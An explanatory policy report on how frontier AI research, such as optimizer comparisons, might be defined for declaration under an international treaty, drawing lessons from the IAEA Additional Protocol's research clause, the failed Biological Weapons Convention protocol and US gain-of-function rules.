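# Which kinds of frontier AI research could be defined tightly enough for treaty declaration

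## What a research declaration needs, and how frontier AI models are made

A research declaration is a state's formal report to an international body about research that a treaty requires it to disclose. Under the Additional Protocol, which expands what states report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), governments already declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it involves no nuclear material. An international agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, might need something similar. It would soon have to settle practical questions, such as which research governments must report when a university group and a frontier laboratory both test a new way of training language models.

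Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. The rule for making these adjustments is called the optimizer. For years the standard optimizer was AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, while a newer one, Muon, works on whole matrices of parameters at a time. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW and Muon, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using hardware equal to about twelve Nvidia H100 chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses Muon for most parts of its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a training run with Muon on 45 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers cut text and images.

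The university work also matters to the laboratory. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of Muon and its relatives over a well-tuned AdamW shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times the speed at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Anyone planning a larger model would want to know whether the advantage then disappears. Apparently it does not. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), whose code Nvidia has released, reports that Muon and a similar optimizer still beat AdamW on multi-billion-parameter models trained on trillions of tokens. The same research is therefore done at a university, at a chip company and for a commercial model, and the activity differs only in scale.

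### What a declaration is for

A declaration gives inspectors a statement to compare with other evidence. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* explains that the agency's analysts check whether a state's reports agree with one another, and then with inspection results, scientific literature, commercial satellite images and information from third parties. They raise any inconsistencies with the state. In the 1990s the IAEA reported numerous unresolved inconsistencies between its inspection data and North Korea's declarations, and said that it could not draw any conclusion about whether the country's initial report was complete. These inconsistencies were enough to raise the alarm, and the IAEA could find them only because it had declarations to compare with its data.

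*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this structure to AI. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. A definition matters most in the search for undeclared work. Suppose an intelligence service discovers an optimizer project that a government never reported. If the treaty's wording plainly covers the project, the omission is a breach whatever the project was for. If the wording is loose, the government can reply that it read the treaty differently, and inspectors would have to argue over what the wording means.

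Research can be declared without being banned. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, distinguishes controlled research, which inspectors monitor, from banned research, for which he thinks penalties could plausibly include prison. He guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Much of that effect would come from deterrence, which also discourages legal research close to what is banned. Over-inclusion, where a definition covers ordinary research it was not meant to reach, is therefore much more serious in a criminal prohibition than in a declaration requirement. A doctoral student whose optimizer study might be illegal will probably choose another subject, whereas if the study only has to be declared, her university can fill in a form and she can continue.

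The tolerance has limits. A form may disclose an unpublished method, and a register with a hundred thousand trivial entries would bury the few that inspectors need to see. Much also depends on what other requirements come with the form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) divides AI training runs into three bands by the amount of computing they use: small runs go unreported, larger ones must be reported in advance, and the largest are illegal. But in the middle band, inspectors also receive access to all the code and data, and must approve the run in writing before it begins. This makes the requirement a licence, since a declaration alone would leave the laboratory free to start.

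### From small experiments to deployment

Work on a frontier model begins with small experiments. A team trains many small models, changes one thing at a time and keeps what helps. In the Stanford study, for example, the researchers tuned every optimizer on models of up to about half a billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. Laboratories retest promising ideas at larger sizes because many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, as Scher notes from practitioners' accounts.

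The next step is pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then shape the pretrained model's skills and behaviour in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, and they alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training has usually needed less computing than pretraining but much more human labour. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software and deploys it, either to customers or only to its own staff. If only staff use it, outsiders may not learn that it exists. These stages overlap, since developers keep fine-tuning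 models after deploying them.

The final training run, which produces a named model, takes a minority of what developers spend on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, models the companies never released and similar work. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the calculations may be lower than their share of the spending. Even so, most of the work a research treaty would cover happens before there is a product.

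### Measuring the work

In AI, computing power is called compute, and the term covers two quantities. One is the total number of arithmetic operations in a piece of work, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, is that of the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The other quantity is the capacity of the hardware, which analysts express in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, for research and for serving its products combined.

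The total number of operations depends on how many chips are used and how long they run. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform roughly 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a week. A small cluster can therefore reach a large total if it runs for long enough, and a treaty that counted only operations or only chips would still let developers use fewer chips for longer.

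The university group is tiny on either measure. The longest runs of its largest model used about 192 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb for training, that comes to about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about 360,000 times as much compute.

### Four tests for a definition

*Can the drafters describe the activity by what people do, without asking why?* "Training a language model with two or more optimizers and comparing the results" describes an activity, whereas "research intended to advance frontier AI" describes a motive, which the Stanford group and DeepSeek could each admit or deny as it suited them. Scher and colleagues give a usable example of the first kind when they define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. An engineer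 can tell whether such a process is taking place. The drawback of this approach is breadth. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is possibly too broad and that it should not cover a spellchecker. But they also worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for a new approach outside its wording. That would be under-inclusion, a definition's failure to capture research it was meant to cover.

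*Does the activity have a feature that an outsider could measure?* Arms control negotiators have long preferred numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for limits that avoid disputes over qualitative language. Baker and colleagues likewise deal with rules that negotiators can state as measurable properties of models, data and code. They cover only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking anything smaller could mean intruding on minor clusters and even consumer hardware. A comparison of optimizers on twelve H100-equivalents is far below that scale. Inspectors could still examine the Stanford study because the group published its code and the records of its runs. A treaty can't rely on such voluntary openness, since a company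 that made the same comparison privately would leave inspectors very little to find.

*How much ordinary machine learning does the definition catch?* *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers papers from leading language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that stated how many graphics processors (the chips that do most AI training) they used, 35.9% reported one or two and 11.7% reported nine or more. These figures are incomplete, because only about half of that year's papers named both the type and the number of their chips. They are consistent with a 2024 survey, cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four such chips at once and 85% had no budget for renting more.

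A definition that covered every optimizer comparison would thus fill the register with work done on a handful of chips. If the treaty instead exempted anything on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, most university projects would not have to be declared, though the Stanford study still would. But Scher reports an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The exemption would therefore also exclude much of the research the treaty was meant to cover. A higher threshold would exempt more university projects but miss more of the innovations, and no threshold would exempt all the ordinary research while still covering all the important innovations.

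*How easily can a team split or relabel a project so that it falls outside the definition?* Optimizer research is very easy to split or relabel. Wen and colleagues tuned their eleven optimizers separately in six combinations of model size and quantity of data, which took a great many runs, none of them large. A treaty that assessed each run separately would miss the project. Assessing whole projects would require someone to decide where one ends and the next begins, and a laboratory with something to hide would draw those boundaries to suit itself. It could also describe the whole comparison as routine product engineering.

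Drafters can close some of these loopholes. The text by Scher and colleagues includes large-scale searches for good settings in its definition of a training run. It counts FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or as raw operations, whichever is higher, which removes an obvious way to shrink the total by changing the number format. It also forbids states to break up a cluster of chips to avoid declaring it. These provisions deal with quantities and help less against relabelling, where the calculations stay the same and only the description changes. That is another reason to define an activity by what people do.

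### What the literature has left open

Research on how to verify an AI agreement has moved ahead of research on what the agreement should cover. Baker and colleagues treat writing effective rules as a separate, unsolved problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart use thresholds for pretraining compute as a proxy. They consider restricting dangerous development directly a better goal, but think the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss it. Scher's June 2026 paper is the closest to the subject because it concerns research specifically. It catalogues 28 ways governments might verify restrictions, but treats the choice of which research to restrict as out of scope.

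This division of labour is reasonable, but the two halves are hard to separate. Scher observes that how easily monitors could recognise forbidden experiments from chip activity depends on how the restrictions are defined. If a treaty covered optimizer comparisons of every size, monitoring large data centres would miss many of them, because he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100-equivalents. If it covered only training above some high FLOP total, monitors would have a quantity to measure, but Stanford would not have to report any of its research.

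## Nuclear fuel-cycle research: the definition in the Additional Protocol

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1990s and agreed on a definition of declarable research that contains no numerical threshold. The definition is in Article 18.a of the Model Additional Protocol, the 1997 text on which each state bases its own agreement with the IAEA. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had an Additional Protocol in force together with a basic safeguards agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Each of those governments has to decide which of its laboratories' projects meet the definition.

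### Why the IAEA asks about research without nuclear material

Before 1991 the IAEA's inspectors mainly checked that the uranium and plutonium a state had declared were where they should be. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) recounts how inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme under this approach, even though some of the work took place right next to buildings they were visiting. They had access to certain points in declared facilities and very little information about nuclear work elsewhere in the country.

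A state can do much of this work without nuclear material. A gas centrifuge, for example, spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. The gas nearer the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and many weapons need. Much of the difficulty is in making a rotor that survives such speeds, and engineers can build one and spin it empty. They can also develop pulsed columns and centrifugal contactors, which separate plutonium from dissolved reactor fuel, without using any plutonium. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), its advice to governments on what to report, gives all three as examples of equipment that developers can bring to an advanced level before they introduce nuclear material.

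The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates that a state that already has plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) could turn it into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. The estimate assumes that the necessary plants exist and that the state has tested its processes, for instance by making dummy components from substitute materials. Research declarations let the agency follow a programme years earlier, while engineers are still working out how to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

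### What Article 18.a covers

The article defines declarable research as research and development "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of seven items. States must report any such research that they fund, specifically authorise, control or commission. For research with no state involvement, the duty is weaker and covers only three of the items.

| Listed item | What it involves | Does the duty extend to purely private research? |
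|---|---|---|
| Conversion of nuclear material | Changing uranium or plutonium from one chemical form to another | No |
| Enrichment of nuclear material | Changing the proportions of isotopes, usually to raise the share of uranium-235 | Yes |
| Nuclear fuel fabrication | Making fuel pellets, rods and assemblies | No |
| Reactors | Sustaining a chain reaction for power, research or the production of isotopes | No |
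| Critical facilities | Studying chain reactions in assemblies that run at very low power | No |
| Reprocessing of nuclear fuel | Separating uranium and plutonium from the other contents of used fuel | Yes |
| Processing of certain waste | Separating elements from intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 | Yes |

The word "specifically" excludes research with general uses, even if a nuclear plant benefits from it. Research on stronger steel, for example, may help an enrichment plant, but it also helps many other factories. The IAEA interprets the rest of the phrase broadly. It counts research that improves an existing process and the parts of a larger project that involve no nuclear material, even if other parts do.

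The article then excludes theoretical or basic scientific research. It also excludes research on industrial uses of radioisotopes, on medical, hydrological and agricultural applications, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance. Without these exclusions, hospitals that treat cancer with radioisotopes and hydrologists who trace groundwater with them might have to ask whether the protocol applied to their research.

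A project's size does not affect whether it must be declared. In one of the IAEA's sample entries, a government declares an international comparison of ways to manage nuclear waste, which has so far consisted of a literature review and some planning.

A government fills in a short form with the project's title and number, its own connection to the work, a brief description, the objectives and how far the team has met them, and any foreign partners. It also states the intended application if this isn't obvious from the objectives. The address must be precise enough for an inspector to find the place. The IAEA wants a description of each project or programme but says it does not need technical details. Governments update the list by 15 May each year and include a project one last time after it has stopped.

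### Two questions for borderline research

The hardest term in the article is "theoretical or basic scientific research". The IAEA describes this as work on a fundamental aspect of a process, done to add to scientific knowledge rather than for a particular application, though the results may later be applied. To decide whether a project is basic, it advises governments to ask whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application relates directly, at least in part, to developing one of the seven listed items. If both answers are yes, the government should declare the project.

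Suppose a chemist measures the rates of certain reactions for a process that would reprocess used reactor fuel. The work is declarable because it would have a direct application if it succeeded, and reprocessing is on the list. Another chemist does similar work to recover a medical isotope from a target that has been in a reactor. That work would also have a direct application, but the government need not report it because medicine is not on the list.

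The IAEA applies the same reasoning to more complicated projects in its sample declarations for an invented country called Ruritania. In one, a government laboratory is studying whether it could use lasers to enrich uranium. A university developed the method to separate stable (non-radioactive) isotopes. The laboratory will examine two commercially available laser systems, estimate the cost of enrichment and design some test equipment. It handles no uranium, a private sponsor pays for the work, and the idea may well prove impractical. Ruritania still declares the study, because success would apply directly to enrichment. The university's original work was presumably exempt, since stable isotopes are not nuclear material, and the duty to declare began only when somebody tried to adapt the method to uranium.

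In another sample entry, a university's nuclear engineering department is writing a program to calculate how fuel burns and how radioactive products build up in several types of reactor core. Private utilities and the science ministry sponsor it. The project is done entirely on computers, but the IAEA states that simulations and feasibility studies count when they address the development of a listed item. In the following year's update, the team has found that nobody knows certain neutron cross-sections (the probabilities of particular nuclear reactions) accurately enough for its purposes, so it begins a side study to look for better data and see whether new measurements are possible. A physics department that measured the same cross-sections out of curiosity could reasonably call the work basic research, but Ruritania reports the side study as part of the reactor project.

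The list also includes an oven that bakes fuel pellets. Many ceramics firms design ovens, and this one is declarable only because it will be used for nuclear fuel.

The same work can therefore be declarable in one laboratory and exempt in another, depending on the use the researchers intend. To that extent, the nuclear definition fails the test of describing an activity by what people do, not why they do it. But it depends only on a narrow, technical purpose. Ruritania has to say that its lasers are for enriching uranium, but not whether the uranium is for power stations or bombs. Outsiders can often check such a technical purpose from the equipment a team buys, who sponsors it and which elements it is trying to separate.

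### Where governments have to use judgement

The IAEA's first guidelines, published in August 1997, mostly repeated the treaty's wording on research. Governments and the agency soon found that this was not enough. The 2004 edition added the two questions and more explanation, but the IAEA concedes in it that the guidelines cannot cover every case. Governments still need to use judgement, and the agency encourages them to consult it when unsure.

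Basic research is still hard to classify, even with the two questions. In another sample, a university's chemical engineering department separates plutonium and three other elements from high-level waste on a laboratory scale, both to study the chemistry and to explore a potential application in waste treatment. Ruritania declares the project, which suggests that a partly scientific motive does not exempt research that also has a listed application. The same experiments might be classified differently if the grant proposal did not mention the application.

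Safety research raises a different difficulty because the article doesn't exclude it, yet it overlaps considerably with subjects the article does exclude, which are health effects, environmental effects and maintenance. The IAEA considers safety inherent in developing a nuclear process. Governments should therefore declare research on preventing accidental chain reactions, on removing heat from a reactor that has lost its coolant, and on instruments for controlling reactors. They don't have to declare studies of the long-term effects of low radiation doses on people, or of how radioactive substances move through the environment.

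Some of the resulting distinctions are very fine and can separate projects meant to prevent the same accident. Designing a reactor's emergency cooling system is declarable research, but developing a device to check the pipes of its cooling circuit is not, because the IAEA counts that as maintenance.

Governments can tolerate this partly because a single borderline case has modest consequences. Article 4 of the protocol, quoted in the IAEA's 2016 guidance, bars the agency from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The agency can ask a government to clarify an entry, and it can request access to a declared research site to resolve a question or an inconsistency. A ministry that honestly misclassifies a pipe sensor can expect an inquiry from the agency. A government that wants to hide an enrichment study could use the same latitude to describe it as basic research. Inspectors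 would then need other evidence, such as purchases of equipment, before they could challenge the description.

The definition and the test do not appear to have changed since 2004. The 2016 guidance restates the duty to report research and again recommends consultation in cases of doubt. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still cites the 2004 guidelines as the reference on declarations, and the IAEA's catalogue shows no later edition. The UK government (2018) used the same term, "nuclear fuel cycle-related research and development activities", in its protocol two decades after the model text. The protocol is the only legal text and the guidelines are not binding, but nearly every state that had submitted declarations before 2004 had followed the guidelines.

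### How the drafters limited the duty on private research

The review's second volume, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), follows the research clause through its drafts. In the debates they recount, delegations argued mostly about whose research a government could be responsible for reporting, and much less about how to define fuel-cycle research.

The first draft, from the IAEA's Secretariat (its permanent staff), would have required each state to describe all fuel-cycle research that used no nuclear material, wherever it took place, so far as the state knew of it. Germany objected in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear work. It said that most of this work needed no registration or licence, and that the state often had no control over it.

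The Secretariat then divided the reporting duty by type of research. A state would report all research on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of waste containing nuclear material, whoever conducted it. For conversion, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical assemblies and accelerators, it would report only research that it owned, funded or authorised. (Accelerators, which physicists and hospitals also use, do not appear in the final list.) Japan replied that governments could not usually obtain such information from companies or guarantee that it was correct.

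In June 1996 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee to finish the text, and representatives of 61 states attended its first meetings that July, according to the IAEA. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to delete the duty to report research that did not involve nuclear material. Argentina wanted to limit the reporting of private research to enrichment and reprocessing. Germany proposed moving private research to a separate article with a weaker obligation, but the United States and most other speakers opposed this.

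The chairman nevertheless adopted Germany's structure in his next draft. Governments would have to declare research they were involved in, and make "every reasonable effort" to provide information about private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste. The draft also narrowed the waste category to material containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. Mexico complained that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes. The chairman answered that it implied a very serious effort, and the phrase stayed in the text.

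The remaining duty to declare private research covers the work that matters most for weapons. Enrichment can produce highly enriched uranium, and reprocessing separates plutonium, which a state could also recover from some kinds of waste. Private research on fuel pellets or reactor software is much less useful to inspectors judging whether a country could make a bomb.

The Board approved the protocol in May 1997, less than a year after the committee first met. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, attributes this speed to the fairly complete draft the committee started with. It also describes the five years of reappraisal that preceded the negotiation.

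### Why the definition has lasted

The main reason is that there are only seven items, all of them physical, and the meaning of each does not depend on the method used. The IAEA defines enrichment in one sentence, as a process that alters the ratio of an element's isotopes, and it defines reprocessing just as briefly. Engineers can enrich uranium with centrifuges, porous barriers, lasers or electromagnets, and the article covers research on all of them without naming any. It would also cover a method that nobody has yet invented, if that method produced enriched uranium.

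The list also covers little unrelated research, even without a minimum size. Few people separate plutonium from used fuel unless they have an interest in nuclear fuel or nuclear waste. A government can probably name most of the institutions it needs to ask.

If a state conceals its research, inspectors have a second chance to detect a weapons programme, because the state must still obtain nuclear material and the IAEA measures that material. The agency's accounting uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as the approximate amount from which a state might make one explosive device. The research definition can therefore be somewhat imprecise, since safeguards do not depend on it alone.

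Because the definition is so precise, it leaves out some relevant research. All seven items concern making, using or treating nuclear material, and none covers weapon design. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the protocol's separate equipment lists also omit dual-use items (goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses). The drafters accepted these gaps to get a text that most governments would sign. The definition has lasted a long time, which shows that governments find it workable. This is weaker evidence that they report everything they should, because nobody can count the projects they leave out.

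### What an AI equivalent would need

An AI treaty would need a comparable list of processes that an engineer could recognise whatever method a laboratory used. Such a list is hard to write because a definition based on a method, such as "training by gradient descent", would miss researchers who switched to another, while one based on a broad result, such as "making models more capable", would cover most of the field. Enriched uranium is useful to drafters because it is a narrow, measurable result.

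The Stanford comparison of optimizers shows what happens without such a result. If the study succeeded, it would have a direct application in training language models faster, but whether that application is on the list depends on the drafters' wording. If they list the training of language models, the Stanford team has to declare its study, and so does every student who compares two optimizers for a thesis. If they list only the training of frontier models, a company that runs the same comparison for its next large model has to declare it, while Stanford can plausibly say it had no such model in mind. The chemist who recovers medical isotopes at least makes a different product from the one who reprocesses fuel, whereas an optimizer that works on a small language model is the same product when a frontier laboratory uses it.

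Exempting AI research by field of use would work badly. The Additional Protocol can exempt medical research because a medical isotope is a separate product with its own production process. A general-purpose AI model can serve hospitals, banks and armies after a single training run. If a treaty exempted medical AI, a laboratory could call its general model medical, and inspectors would have no separate process to look for.

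Safety research might be easier to handle. Drafters could borrow the IAEA's solution and require states to declare it because it is part of developing the system, which would add some paperwork. An exemption for safety would be easy to abuse, since developers use much the same post-training methods to make a model behave well as to make it more useful.

The nuclear compromise on private research would not work for AI. Companies develop most frontier models, so a duty to make "every reasonable effort" would leave most frontier development under the weaker obligation. An AI treaty would need to apply the full duty to company research, and governments would need domestic laws that let them collect the information. Licensing could achieve the same thing indirectly. The IAEA counts licensing as state involvement, so under the nuclear wording a government that specifically licensed a company's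 research would have to declare it.

Finally, someone would have to keep the explanations up to date. The IAEA could revise its guidelines without amending the treaty, but almost seven years passed between the first and second editions. AI developers can adopt a new training method much faster than that. An AI agency would probably have to publish new examples every year, and it would need technical staff who could answer a ministry's questions about a particular project before the declaration was due.

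## Biological research: definitions that proved harder to agree

Biological inspectors have no scarce material to count, as nuclear inspectors do with enriched uranium, because microbes multiply and a weapons programme can start from a small sample. The research methods are also hard to tell apart. A microbiologist who studies how a bacterium causes disease uses much the same cultures, animals and genetic methods whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. Governments have nevertheless tried to define sensitive biological research. In the 1990s, negotiators in Geneva listed topics and organisms that states would have to declare. More recently, the United States has defined the research it will not fund by the results an experiment might produce.

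### The draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but contains no means of checking that states comply. In 1995 its member states, meeting as the Ad Hoc Group, began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations. They kept a single running draft and put square brackets around wording they had not agreed on.

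Biodefence, or work on protection against biological attack, was an obvious subject for declarations because studying such protection requires knowing a good deal about how an attack would work. The February draft in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) contains four rival versions of the duty to declare current biodefence work. One covers programmes "designed to" detect an attack and reduce its effects, and another covers research whose product would directly protect people, animals or plants. The other two cover activities with "direct applications" for such protection, or activities carried out for that purpose.

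Under two of these versions, a state would also have summarised its research by topic. Both lists of topics include prophylaxis (preventing disease, for example with vaccines), pathogenicity and virulence (whether and how severely an agent causes disease), diagnostic techniques, aerobiology (work with airborne biological particles), medical treatment, and toxinology or toxicology (the study of toxins and poisons). Ordinary medical research covers nearly all of these topics. Inspectors could have learned from the summaries what kinds of biodefence work a state was doing, but the state would first have had to decide which work was biodefence, mostly based on each project's purpose.

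Delegations also disagreed over details. In a similar list for past programmes, the words "detection", "physical protection" and "decontamination" were in brackets, as were possible starting dates in 1925, 1946 and 1975. The drafters tried to exclude small projects by setting a minimum for staff time, but one version left the number blank and another had five person-years in brackets.

A separate part of the draft covered work with listed agents (the organisms and toxins named in an annex), whether or not the work was linked to biodefence. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's next *Procedural Report* (April 1999) contains two definitions of such work. One covers almost any handling of a listed agent, including diagnosis and the maintenance of culture collections. The other covers any handling or production that uses genetic modification techniques, "whatever the outcome".

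The broad definition would have included hospitals that test patients for a listed disease. The February draft therefore exempted laboratories that handled the agents only for diagnosis, treatment, hygiene tests on food and water, or tests of products such as vaccines. Negotiators still disagreed about whether to exempt academic research as well. Without that exemption, the register would have filled up with the ordinary work of microbiology departments, but the exemption would have allowed a government to keep a sensitive project off the register by placing it at a university.

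Delegations even disputed whether the group could define the central terms. Some argued that a definition of "biological weapon" would amend the Convention, which the group had no mandate to do, while others thought that verification was impossible without one. By February 2000 the draft still contained about 1,500 brackets. Disarmament Diplomacy's *The BWC Protocol Negotiation 18th Session* (2000) reports that the argument over definitions had become more political and was probably tied to disputes elsewhere in the text.

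In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a 210-page compromise text (Rissanen 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, compared it with the negotiators' draft. Fifteen of its definitions kept essentially the same wording, with the brackets removed and a choice made between the alternatives. Tóth dealt with over-inclusion mainly by setting minimum sizes and narrowing the activities that counted. High-containment laboratories with less than 100 square metres of working space would not have to report under that heading, and neither would a biodefence programme that consisted of one person reading the literature. Work with listed agents would count only if it involved certain kinds of production, genetic engineering or aerosols. Pearson and his co-authors favoured the protocol, so their praise for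 these choices is unsurprising, but their comparison shows that Tóth was able to turn the disputed draft into a complete set of definitions.

### Why the talks failed

The United States rejected Tóth's text on 25 July 2001, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Explaining the decision to the group, the American negotiator, Mahley, estimated that the relevant facilities in the United States alone numbered in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and said that their number and locations changed frequently (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

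Mahley contrasted biological facilities with chemical plants. The ingredients of chemical weapons have commercial uses too, but they are toxic and corrosive, and economics confines their production to a limited number of recognisable plants. A state's failure to declare such a plant would itself be suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work, so a protocol would produce declarations from what he called an "almost randomly-selected set of facilities".

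A limit of 100 square metres is clear, but if Mahley was right, a laboratory below it could be just as useful to a weapons programme as one above it, and inspectors would have the wrong list of laboratories. He saw the same problem in biodefence. Generous exclusions would let a state hide a substantial programme in laboratories it had no duty to declare, while declaring everything would expose secrets about how a country meant to defend itself.

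Mahley's other objections had little to do with defining research. He argued that visits would put commercial secrets at risk and find nothing at a guilty facility, that parts of the text would prevent ratification by the US Senate, and that some states wanted to use the protocol to dismantle existing export controls. The Arms Control Association blamed a new US administration known to dislike arms treaties for blocking the last step.

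The disputes over definitions slowed the negotiation, but they do not explain why it ended when it did. Mahley acknowledged that other delegations had studied the same text and judged it good enough, which suggests that many governments could have accepted the wording. The protocol never came into force, so nobody found out whether the declarations would have been complete or useful.

Governments still exchange some of this information. Since 1991 they have agreed to report each year on their biodefence research, including its objectives and costs, on forms published by the United Nations. A newer round of talks, which produced the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers compliance and verification and leaves the 1994 mandate for a protocol in place. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, delegates were still revising their report in August 2026.

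### American rules on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent to give it a new property or strengthen an existing one, such as the ability to spread between people. Scientists do it to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines, but critics fear that an altered agent could escape. According to Reason (2025), the US government paused funding in 2014 for such work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It resumed funding in 2017, with extra review for the riskiest experiments, and issued a broader policy in 2024.

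The 2024 policy covered work on listed agents, or on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to produce certain outcomes. In May 2025 an executive order by President Trump introduced the category of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, implemented the order that June. Its notice, partly reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), defines the category as research on a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The order also listed seven outcomes and applied to work that would "seek or achieve" any of them and could have significant consequences for society.

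The order is still in force, but a new policy has replaced the 2024 one. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are making an agent more harmful; weakening immunity or vaccines against it; helping it resist treatment or evade detection; making it more stable or easier to spread; changing which hosts or tissues it infects; making a population more susceptible; and recreating an extinct agent.

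A wider category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of these outcomes. The government can fund this work only after an independent national board has checked that it does not fall under the ban. Universities that receive federal money must also report such work each year when someone other than the government pays for it, which is close to the declaration a treaty might require.

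The older American rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy depends on the possible consequences of an experiment (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The new policy can therefore cover an organism that no official thought to list, but scientists can no longer check a list to find out whether the rules apply.

### One experiment under several definitions

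Suppose a university team deletes a gene from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, to find out what the gene does. The team expects the altered bacterium to cause milder disease in mice, which might make it a starting point for a vaccine.

The team is not seeking any of the seven outcomes, and before the experiment it has not achieved one. The ban therefore applies only if there is a "substantial risk" that the bacterium will become more harmful, a term the policy does not define. The policy does define "has the potential" to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no percentage for either term. When nobody knows what a gene does, experts may have little basis for any estimate.

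The team must also consider the consequences for society. The policy's example is an uncontrolled spread that sends so many people to hospital that the health system stops working properly. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so the team could reasonably conclude that even a more harmful strain would not have this effect. A cautious colleague might read the policy just as correctly and disagree, because it only requires that the research "could" have this effect.

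Suppose instead that the infected animals in the altered mice experiment die sooner than usual. The bacterium has become more harmful, which is one of the listed outcomes. If the research may now meet the definition, the team must stop immediately and notify its university and its funder within 24 hours. A team that fails to recognise and report such an unexpected result can lose its funding and be ineligible for new federal money for up to five years. The research may have moved from exempt to prohibited even though the team did exactly what it had planned.

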